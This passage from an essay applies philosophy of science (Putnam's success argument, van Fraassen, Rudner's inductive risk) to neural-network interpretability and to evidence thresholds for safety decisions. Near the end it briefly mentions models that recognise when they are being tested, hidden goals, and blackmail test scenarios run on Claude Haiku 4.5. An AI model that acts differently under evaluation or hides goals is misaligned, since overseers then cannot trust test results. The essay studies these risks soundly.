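The argument from success is a version of one that Hilary Putnam made famous. He said that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to both neural networks and explanations of them. A network that predicts new data well must have captured some of the world's structure. An explanation that correctly predicts the network's activations layer by layer, and survives causal tests, probably captures the network's structure.

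How strong this argument is depends on how often false explanations succeed. Suppose that one in ten proposed explanations of some kind is true. If a steering test works for 80% of true explanations and 60% of false ones, passing it raises the probability that an explanation is true from 10% to only 13%. If a stricter test works for 50% of true explanations but only 1% of false ones, passing it raises the probability to about 85%. In symbols, the odds change by

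$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{false})}.$$

The figures are invented, but the earlier cases show that the denominator can be large. ROME could change a fact at layers that didn't seem to store it, and powerful alignment maps matched an algorithm to networks with random weights. Neither success was a miracle, because the researchers had fitted something until it succeeded. Van Fraassen made the related point that successful theories are common in science because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones.

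The kind of success an explanation has matters more than the amount. An explanation deserves more belief if it predicts an unfamiliar kind of error than if it raises a score that researchers were trying to raise. For example, Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of things and to their written names. This finding explains the mistake and predicts that other written labels will also mislead the model.

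Usefulness can thus be a reason for belief, which a strict pragmatist would deny, but it is often a weak one. Researchers can measure how weak the reason is by running the same procedure on null models and rival explanations and counting how often it works when the explanation is false. Evidence can't settle the remaining dispute between van Fraassen and the realists, because they would make the same predictions and disagree only about whether to call a perfectly successful explanation true. Google DeepMind's team can test its methods on practical tasks without taking a side.

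### Does anyone have to understand it?

An explanation could be true, and even useful, but too complicated for anyone to follow. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes sceptics who expect this to be normal. They argue that as systems become more complex, faithful explanations of them also become more complex, until they are useless to people.

Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study anyway. This is only partly convincing, because people designed the training procedure but not the computations it produced. Kästner and Crook argue more convincingly that researchers can see every weight, run any experiment they like, and build future networks to be easier to study. But complete access doesn't make an explanation short. The largest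 transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and reading their labels at five seconds each would take someone about 20 years of full-time work.

Kästner and Crook also argue that nobody needs to go through a network piece by piece. Patterns repeat, so one description can cover many parameters. For example, a few sentences were enough to describe the curve circuit's 50,000 parameters. If people lack the concepts to describe what a network does, they can invent new ones, as scientists often have. Networks that multiply modulo a prime support this last point, because they looked disorganised until someone put the numbers in the right order.

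Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this hope into a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class, given enough time and good explanations. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. "Alien concepts", which matter to a network's behaviour but which no explanation could make clear to a person, would refute the conjecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true, and they leave the class undefined.

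As it stands, the conjecture would be very hard to refute, because even if nobody understands part of a network, a good explanation might exist that nobody has found. One could test a narrower question by giving people explanations of a fixed length, asking them to predict what a network will do on new inputs, and measuring how their accuracy changes as networks get larger. A steady fall would support the sceptics, at least about the explanations available so far. Leavitt and Morcos cite two similar experiments, one in which saliency maps didn't help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which they helped only slightly.

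Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs at least the weak form of the principle. That seems true only for some purposes. Understanding the part of a network responsible for one dangerous behaviour may be enough to detect that behaviour, even if most of the rest stays obscure. But showing that a network has no hidden goal requires knowing that the obscure parts don't contain one.

A guarantee can hold without a person understanding it. A computer could check a proof that a network is accurate, even if the proof ran to a million lines. A complete trace of a network's computation formally proves what the network outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count such a trace as an explanation, but usually not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. If a good explanation is one that produces understanding, then by definition someone must be able to grasp it, but a guarantee may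 be enough for a safety decision.

### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. He thought we should want more evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

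A simple calculation shows how it works. Let $p$ be the probability that an explanation is true, $c_F$ the cost of relying on it if it is false, and $c_R$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Relying on it has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_R}.$$

If relying on a false explanation is as bad as failing to rely on a true one, one should rely on an explanation once it is more likely than not to be true. If relying on a false explanation would be 99 times worse, the probability that the explanation is true has to exceed 99%. This higher threshold might apply to a claim that a model has no hidden goal, if a company planned to release the model because of that claim.

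High stakes don't always raise the standard, however. Ignoring a true warning is usually a worse mistake than acting on a false one. If ignoring a true sign that a model recognises its tests would be 19 times worse than acting on a false one, it would be right to act at any probability above 5%. Anthropic withheld the full results of some blackmail scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 partly because it expected the model to recognise the scenarios even when it didn't say so. Evidence can justify such a precaution even if it is far too weak to show that the model believed anything.

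Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave the decision to others. This would be sensible if interpretability papers reported well-founded probabilities, but they usually report a faithfulness score or a case study, neither of which converts into a probability. Rudner had also anticipated the objection. A scientist who reports a probability of 90% is accepting a claim about the evidence, and someone has to decide when that claim is secure enough to publish.

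Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a similar idea to how precise an explanation has to be. A rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about a critical system needs a much more precise one. They compare interpretability to climate science and public health, where practical goals affect what counts as sufficient proof. People may lower the standard for conclusions they like, but setting the threshold before seeing the results would reduce that risk.

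Evidence can help estimate $p$. If researchers recorded how often claims with a given kind of support later failed, they could say how far to trust the next one. Evidence can also help predict the harm a mistake would do, but it can't determine how much weight to give that harm against the benefits of an earlier release. People who stand to lose different things will also set different thresholds. A company bears much of the harm from delaying a model, whereas the public may bear much of the harm if the model is less safe than its explanation suggested, so the company may set a lower threshold for accepting a reassuring claim than the public would.
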